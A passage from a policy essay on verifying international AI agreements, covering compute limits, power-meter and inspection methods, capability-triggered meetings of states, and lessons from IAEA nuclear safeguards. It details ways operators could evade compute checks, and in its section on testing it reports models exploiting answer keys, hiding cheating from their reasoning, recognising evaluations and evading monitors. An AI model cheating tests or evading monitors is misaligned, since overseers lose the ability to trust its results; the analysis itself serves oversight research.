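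100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have begun to apply at runs of 10^26 operations. Inspectors who came every three months could arrive after such a run had finished and find the chips serving customers. The same site would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in under three days.

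*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four would prohibit training above a computation limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The site in the example would need about seven hours to reach the lowest limit and 289 days to reach the highest. Inspectors could catch a run at the highest limit in progress with two well-timed visits a year, but they would need continuous monitoring to catch one at the lowest.

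Compute accounting also leaves some room for cheating. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and in an example from Scher and Thiergart this increases the number of operations by half. A run that requires 10^26 operations without repetition would then occupy the site for 43 days instead of 29. An operator who falsely claimed to have repeated calculations could use the extra two weeks for a secret run of 5 × 10^25 operations.

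### Splitting the run

An operator could train a model for just under three days, save it, serve customers for a week and then continue training from the saved copy. After ten such runs, the model would have received 10^26 operations, although no entry in the register showed more than 10^25. The rule would therefore have to count all the computation in a model's history, and the register would have to record which saved model each run started from. If an operator falsely claimed that a run had started from scratch, a verifier could expose this by repeating the first part of the run.

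The operator could also divide the work among ten sites of 10,000 chips. They would still finish in 29 days if the connections between them caused no delay, or in 58 days if slow connections halved their speed. Each site's records would show only 10^25 operations. If the sites were in ten countries, each government might see only a tenth of the run and find nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could combine in this way, and that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

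One answer is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Training a large model requires the groups to exchange large amounts of data, but a single group can answer users' text questions on its own. Inspectors could check the cabling in person and with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be done within a year using existing equipment, but concede that it might hamper models that produce images or video, and that better methods of distributed training could defeat it. The restriction would also be no use at a site permitted to train large models.

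*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier records a hash and the time of all this traffic, and can later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for it. If a run were split across sites, they would have to exchange data through these connections, so the method could help detect this. It does not cover sites that the operator never declared.

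### What a power meter can show

Training draws electricity in a recognisable rhythm. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Answering users' questions has no steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this difference to look for training. They used a meter on a data centre's power supply, outside the operator's control.

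In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Of the eight ways tested to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. At its strongest, this variation hid 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the method still detected 87 per cent of these runs over a whole day.

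In a small experiment with a real model, this disguise also increased the computation needed to train the model equally well by 93 per cent. With the same increase, the 29-day run in the example would last about 56 days. Nobody knows whether the increase would be the same for a frontier model, because the model in the experiment had only 30 million weights.

The results are promising but rest mainly on simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large data centre and built their own model of how ordinary use draws power. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may draw power in a rhythm like that of training. A cheat could also put a battery between the chips and the meter to smooth out the signal, although inspectors could then meter the battery. Evidence from real hardware is beginning to appear. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU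 Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 on which researchers had hidden training within a workload declared as serving customers.

Even a perfect detector of training would not reveal the size of the run, and power readings are a poor guide to it. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), found that in the worst case the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's declared capacity. A schedule designed to deceive the verifier hid at least 41 per cent. When the verifier could also re-run declared work under known conditions, the most restrictive set-up reduced the possible hidden share to 5.9 per cent.

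If these shares apply to the 4 × 10^19 operations a second that the example site achieves, an operator who could hide 41 per cent would complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in about 71 days. An operator who could hide 5.9 per cent would need about 16 months. Power meters are therefore much more useful combined with re-running than alone.

### Sites that nobody declared

Meters and inspectors are useful only at sites the verifier knows about. To find other sites, a verifier could start with chip sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent of the chips, although the group was not trying to find every site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace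 many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A million chips would be enough for ten hidden sites like the one in the example. Hiding even one would be difficult, because 100,000 chips draw about 100 megawatts and satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (10,000 H100 chips), mainly by their large cooling equipment. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

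How much a hidden site matters depends on the computation limit. A site with 10,000 chips would need 289 days to perform 10^26 operations, which gives spies and whistleblowers time to find it. If the limit were 10^25, the same site could reach it in 29 days. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so governments would have to lower the limit over time to guard against the same dangers. As they lowered it, the sites they needed to find would become smaller and more numerous.

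New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and later check a random sample at their declared addresses. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip is close to the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

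### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of check. The first would use security features inside AI chips to keep a signed record of each job. The second would attach network taps to the hardware to copy some of the data passing between chips, and the third would attach sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. In principle, each check could expose any large violation by itself.

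The technical layers have different weaknesses. Features inside the chip would show most clearly what it is doing, but the verifier would have to trust a chip that a rival country may have designed or made. Parties could examine network taps and sensors more easily and add some of them to existing chips. But sensors are less precise, and the best network taps would require redesigning the equipment around the chips.

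States could start using the human layers soon. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise a false one. Employees would also regularly meet verifiers in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them. Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini.

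Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", but this seems to overstate the independence of the layers that rely on people. A government that confined a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and espionage all at once. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that AI could reduce the number of people such a project needs.

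### What works now and what needs research

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop. The table gives some of their estimates and a main weakness of each method.

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Owners may leave chips out |
| Inspectors who count chips on site | Under 1 year | The host country must admit them |
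| Whistleblowers and interviews | Under 1 year | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Small sites look like other buildings |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Training methods may adapt |
| Power readings compared with approved work | Under 2 years | Inspectors need temporary access to code |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Existing chips may be insecure |
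| Re-running parts of declared training | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the same data centre |
| Chip location from signal times | 2–4 years | A stolen key allows a false location |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip | 2–5 years | Factories must mass-produce new hardware |

The methods at the top of the table need political agreement more than research. States could begin with a register, inspections and protection for whistleblowers, which would probably deter a company with many employees and no help from its government. These measures would be much weaker against a state willing to spend billions on cheating.

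The longer estimates assume that someone does the work. Two years after Scher and Thiergart published them, Kimpson and colleagues still lacked the equipment to test their power meter on a real cluster. A lack of money may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure devices beside AI chips, and a 2025 announcement of an expected $2–10 million more for related hardware. In his reply to the Call, Brakel urged governments to invest more in hardware verification, which seems to be one of the easier requests for them to meet.

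Installing the technology would cost far more than the research. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors would avoid that expense, but precise measurements might require one per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. Scher and Thiergart say that secure devices placed beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

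### Trade secrets and model weights

Companies and governments have good reason to fear inspection. An inspector who copied a frontier model's weights would have the finished model without paying to train it, and the training code might reveal how to build the next one. If the inspector worked for a rival state, the theft could also have military consequences. Even a sensor could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage.

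The risk to secrecy depends on the inspection method. An inspector who counts chips, reads a power meter or checks the cabling doesn't need to see the weights. An evaluator who tests a model without its safeguards, or repeats part of its training, needs to use the weights, though not necessarily in a form that a person can copy. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse all inspection, but it is a serious problem for the most informative kinds.

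Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that could reduce this problem. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so that the developer could not rig the results. The developer would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and check what people carried out. The cluster could take in the weights and training records but release only a short answer, such as whether the model had passed. Both sides would inspect the equipment beforehand.

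A similar arrangement is possible inside a single chip. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the verifier supplies encrypted tests, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But the chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies for 2024.

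Keeping test questions secret stops the developer from preparing its model to pass, but the developer must then worry that a question will extract confidential information. Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" largely protects the developer, but it also prevents a human evaluator from investigating a strange result. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate such results and then have their memories erased. Both sides would have to trust the auditor, which would be hard to justify with present systems.

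Until such technology is ready, states will have to choose between weaker checks and greater access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live at a site and have limited contact with their home country. Brakel says Amodei and Altman have also proposed on-site inspectors. A company might accept inspectors on those terms if they came from a friendly government. It is harder to imagine the United States or China giving the other's inspectors access to the code of its best model.

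### Who would judge the evidence

"Enable verification" could mean that the institution supplies methods, equipment and access, and states decide for themselves what the evidence shows. Amodei described something like this in his briefing to the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed systems that would let states assess frontier AI capabilities and verify commitments. He was not speaking for the leaders, but their wording fits his proposal.

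Such an arrangement is practical because governments already have intelligence agencies and would probably not let an international body spy on them. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. But a developer may trust a neutral inspector more than one from a rival state. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

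Suppose a power meter at the 100,000-chip site indicated training, but the operator said the chips had been processing documents. The institution could publish the readings and the method's error rate, arrange for inspectors to visit, and ask to re-run some of the declared work. If its role was only to enable verification, it would then leave each government to decide whether the operator was telling the truth.

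Large powers could make that decision with their own experts and intelligence. Kenya and Moldova, which both signed the Call, would probably have to rely on someone else's judgement. The institution could help them by publishing a technical finding without declaring that anyone had broken a rule. It could say, for example, that the readings fit a large training run much better than document processing. Publishing such a finding would go further than handing over data but would still be compatible with the leaders' wording.

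## Capability thresholds and the meetings they would trigger

A developer can follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model. It may declare all its chips and run every required test, and the tests may show that the model can break into a power company's network. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland calls for an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which seems intended for such cases. The leaders did not define the thresholds or the meeting's powers, and they did not say who would determine that a threshold had been crossed or how soon states would have to meet.

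### Computation, ability and incidents

Governments could tie a meeting to the amount of computation used in training, to a measured ability, or to a serious incident.

The EU's AI Act already sets a compute threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size. The advantage of a compute threshold is that governments could learn of a crossing before the model exists, because a company plans its computing budget before a training run starts.

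But computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, and this threshold would trigger far too many meetings. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. If each had triggered a meeting, governments would have met about once a month since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly to discuss chatbots similar to those they had discussed the month before.

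A threshold based on measured ability is closer to what the leaders wrote. Companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on which abilities call for which protections, mostly concern help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack and automated AI research. Testers can study help with biological weapons by comparing people who attempt laboratory tasks using the model with people who have only web search. For cyberattack, they give the model a practice network to break into. Automated research is harder to test directly, so evaluators also look at whether a company's progress has sped up.

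The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an unusually exact threshold for automated research. Its "critical" level is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be OpenAI making a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Even the top of that range is well short of five times, although the two baselines differ slightly. A threshold that requires several months of rapid progress also works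 poorly as an alarm, because nobody can confirm that a company has crossed it until those months have passed.

AI safety institutes tend to grade abilities without attaching consequences to the grades. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a hacking task as expert-level if people typically need more than ten years of experience to do it. AISI had tested the first model able to complete such a task that year, but nobody had to stop or meet as a result. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) repeated that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

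If a serious incident triggers the meeting, nobody has to predict what a model might do. The EU code of practice by Samwald and colleagues already sets deadlines for telling the AI Office: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The weakness is that the meeting would come only after the harm. An incident can also give a misleading picture of a model's ability, because a model that escapes from a badly isolated test may be no more capable than rivals whose tests were better isolated.

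| Trigger | Who knows first | Earliest warning | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | The developer | Before training starts | Poor guide to ability |
| Measured ability | The developer, then outside testers | During training | Tests can mislead |
| Serious incident | The victim or the developer | After harm or a near miss | Too late for the first victims |

Computation, test results and incidents would work best if used in sequence. The amount of computation could determine which models developers must test, and a test result could trigger a meeting. An incident would trigger one if the tests had missed the danger.

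### From a test result to a meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) already uses a procedure roughly like this. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, a government must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours of hearing about it. If the outbreak may be an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within another 24 hours. The director-general then convenes a committee of independent experts, but he alone decides whether to declare an emergency. In July 2022, nine of the fifteen experts on the mpox committee opposed a declaration, and he made one anyway. When he declares an emergency, he also issues recommendations to states. They lapse after three months unless he renews them, and no state has to follow them.

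Suppose that states have agreed to meet when a model can take over a realistic corporate network without human help, and that a company finds this ability in an unreleased model.

The company developing a model would be the first to know that it had crossed a threshold. AISI observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a duty to report that began at release would begin too late. An outside tester should then confirm the result, which takes time. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks each, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The roughly 1,000 test runs in an evaluation should in theory finish in about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people check suspicious successes by hand.

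Relying on a single tester would be risky. METR has limited staff and has skipped some notable models. Its list of recent models without a measurement has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. AISI stopped its most dangerous hacking tests after its agents acted against real people during an evaluation, an incident it reported in August 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. If the institution had depended on AISI, it could not have checked models against its cyberattack threshold for several weeks, while such attacks were in the news.

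The company or its government would then have to report the result. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The proposed institution would need this power even more. Doctors abroad can recognise a virus once it crosses borders, but an unreleased model leaves no trace outside the company, so other governments would depend on employees willing to talk.

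Even an open report might contain little evidence. When METR studied Anthropic's research, the company had the right to remove confidential material from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That worry is legitimate and would apply more strongly to a report circulated among 193 governments. A small panel could see all the evidence and share only its conclusion with the other states, but some of them would then have to trust experts they had not chosen.

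A confirmed result showing that a model has crossed the threshold could trigger a meeting of the member states automatically, since a meeting alone does not seem to need a declaration. If the states had to vote first, the developer's home country could lobby against the meeting. A single official can act faster, but may hesitate to offend the governments that fund the organisation. The WHO declared the West African Ebola outbreak an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported it. The official's judgement could be reserved for anything more serious than a meeting.

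Every member state could attend by video link. The government of the developer's country would have to attend, as would someone from the company who could answer technical questions. Neither would be accused of wrongdoing, contrary to the Norwegian summary, which described the institution as summoning states for crossing limits.

A meeting modeled on the WHO's could only make recommendations. Participants might ask the company to delay a wide release, to let software makers use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software first, and to explain its test methods so that rivals could look for the same ability. Governments can ignore such advice. After the WHO declared the coronavirus an emergency on 30 January 2020, so many governments waited to act that an independent panel later called February a lost month. But states can agree on advice quickly, and a government that would never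 accept binding orders might still send a delegate.

The comparison with disease is weakest when it comes to publicity. Announcing that a company has built a model with a certain ability shows every rival that the ability is within reach and may encourage them to hurry, whereas a WHO announcement does not make a virus spread faster. The earliest meeting might therefore have to be confidential, which would conflict with the institution's aim of increasing transparency.

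### How soon states would have to meet

METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, so the horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model works. METR's latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They find that horizons on its largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have reached up to 27 hours. Over a year, this gives:

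12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings

2^3.33 ≈ 10

Heads of government gather at the UN General Assembly every September. If the trend continued, the horizon would grow tenfold between sessions, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. If a model crossed a threshold at a random point in the year, the next session would be six months away on average, and the horizon would triple by then.

This rules out an annual meeting but does not set a deadline. The deadline depends more on how long only two or three companies have an ability. During that time, they can choose their customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can download them and nobody can recall them.

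*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated this delay from scores on a broad index of AI performance. It counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matched it. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, but the 64-day figure matters here because it is how long the world had between the closed model and the open-weight one.

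Assume that testers start when the closed model appears and need 14 days to confirm the crossing. Assume also that companies and governments need 30 days after the meeting to do something useful, such as repairing software. The second number is a guess, and many organisations take longer. The time left for calling the meeting is:

64 − 14 − 30 = 20 days

A lag of 93 days would leave 49 days. The margin varies widely for other open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, which would leave 27 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, which would leave 86, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, which would leave 131.

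Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. AISI found in its own tests that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A four-month lag would give states about 76 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months for long tasks, which would give them about 90 days.

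An institution can't know in advance which of these lags will apply, so it should prepare for a short one. A rule that states meet within two to three weeks of a confirmed result would fit even the 64-day case. That is fast for diplomats but possible, since the Security Council heard from Altman and Amodei two days after the leaders published the Call. States would have to agree on an agenda, a chair and a list of participants before any model crossed a threshold, because two to three weeks would be much too short to negotiate them each time.

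If the company reported the ability before release, everyone would gain time. But Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In that case, the ability existed for some time before his count began, and anyone who had stolen the weights would have had it too.

### How far to trust the trend

The estimated growth rate depends little on how precisely the task times are known. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exact, although some estimates are based on only a few attempts or none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If a doubling time of 3.6 months changed by that much, the yearly increase would still be between eight and thirteen times.

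The horizons are much less certain. In the same analysis, a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that equals 4.3 months of progress, more than the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A threshold of "forty hours" could therefore bring states together months too early or after the weights were public. Agreeing on a score on a fixed set of tasks would be safer, because an error in the human times would then affect how people described the threshold but not when a model crossed it.

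Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone extrapolating from 27 hours.

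A more damaging objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal AI use. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so models would cross an hours-based threshold a year and a half later on OpenAI's real work than on METR's tasks, even if both horizons grew at METR's rate. Naam thinks the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, which would widen the gap.

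METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. How much this matters depends on the danger. Unlike running a research programme, breaking into a network resembles METR's tasks, since the attacker knows at once whether it has worked and can try again. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason to distrust time horizons as a threshold for automated research, but a weaker reason to relax about cyberattacks.

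Extrapolation has also produced forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she guessed 24, but by March she already thought her guess was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from newer tasks, so the comparison is loose, but anyone who had planned meetings around the older trend would have planned too few.

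The open-weight lag is even harder to project because it depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. A single decision in Beijing or Seattle could lengthen it by months.

### Whether anyone can tell that a model has crossed

As models improve, testers run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of progress, horizons would take about thirteen months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, and by November it was using harder ones. Such tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks at more than a million dollars. Governments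 could easily afford this, but testing organisations have to raise the money again every time the models catch up.

More money would not prevent cheating. A model may appear to pass a difficult test when it has found the answer key or exploited a fault in the test environment. Every model that AISI tested for this behaviour attempted it. Asking the models did not reliably reveal the cheating, which was also often missing from their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working towards an answer. A high score on a dangerous task is still better evidence than a low one, but someone has to check how the model got it. This is part of why METR needs one to two weeks.

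A low score can understate a model's abilities, because a model that recognises a test may hold back. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising a test is not the same as deliberately failing it, and the card does not show that Astra hid a dangerous ability. But testers have less reason to trust a low score from such a model.

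Testers have been able to look for both problems by reading the model's reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. During AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let monitors catch a model doing something undesirable. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

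These findings are mainly about supervising models at work, but they also matter for thresholds. If a model no longer writes down how it reached an answer, a tester who sees it fail can't easily tell whether it couldn't do the task or held back. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

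States could respond by treating a threshold as crossed, and meeting, once competent testers can no longer rule out that a model has the ability in question, without waiting for proof. Anthropic applied such a rule to itself in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

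This rule would produce false alarms, and after several of them delegates might start sending junior colleagues instead. But a needless video conference does far less harm than a needless ban. The leaders asked only for a meeting, and evidence too uncertain to justify stopping a company can still justify a meeting.

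## Enforcement and the comparison with the atomic energy agency

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes no means of enforcement, and a meeting of states can end in advice that the developer's government ignores. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects and reports but can't fine a government, close a plant or seize uranium. Other governments decide what to do about its findings. The comparison suggests stronger powers because many people think of the IAEA as the body that stops countries from building nuclear weapons.

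### How nuclear inspection works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it must declare all its nuclear material, keep accounts of it and admit inspectors. More than 180 states have such agreements. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which had all tested bombs before 1967, are exempt, although each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection.

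Inspectors audit a nuclear plant much as they would a warehouse, by comparing what should be there with what is:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors judge the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They visit more often where a government could quickly turn the material into a weapon. Under the agency's guidelines, they should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

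The accounts never balance exactly, because instruments are imprecise. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone could gradually take enough for a bomb without it showing in the accounts. Seals and cameras make this much harder but don't remove the uncertainty. The power meters that Kimpson and colleagues tested have a similar weakness. Governments have relied on nuclear inspection for decades despite this flaw, so rejecting AI inspection for a similar one would be odd.

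A state's accounts can also balance even if it has a plant that it never declared. The IAEA therefore drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can choose to accept. A state with a protocol in force must also declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuges and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for dust, because enrichment leaves traces that are hard to remove. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

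### From a finding to a penalty

When inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors, which votes on whether it amounts to non-compliance. If so, the Board asks the state to correct the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board itself can only cut off technical help, ask for the return of equipment and suspend the state's rights as a member. Only the Security Council or individual governments can impose harsher penalties.

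In the 1980s the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme. Its inspectors regularly visited declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi engineers worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site. The agency uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War of 1991 and the Security Council had ordered it to admit inspectors almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop inspectors from photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq gave way because it was under sanctions and feared more bombing, and inspectors then spent years dismantling the programme.

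In March 2003 the agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The agency had no power to order punishment, and it also had no power to stop the United States and its allies from invading that same month.

In North Korea, the inspectors succeeded in finding a discrepancy. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council that April, but the Council only urged it to cooperate. The United States then negotiated a freeze of the nuclear programme, but the freeze collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty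 in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the programme five days after the test, more than thirteen years after the Board's first report.

Inspection works far better when the government being inspected wants to be believed. South Africa, which signed the Call, built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. The IAEA then checked the country's production records and concluded that it had declared all its nuclear material. A frontier developer that wanted to prove it had stopped a project might also welcome inspectors.

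### Iran since June 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day and the visit never took place. The United States later joined the bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

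Iran suspended cooperation later that month. It has since let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station, but not into the bombed ones. The agency last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg. In significant quantities, this is:

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

This agrees with the estimate by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the stock could yield up to ten bombs. Inspectors should have checked it every month but have not seen it for about a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

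On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the existing sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members had voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The Council discussed the Board's report on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because of Russia's and China's vetoes.

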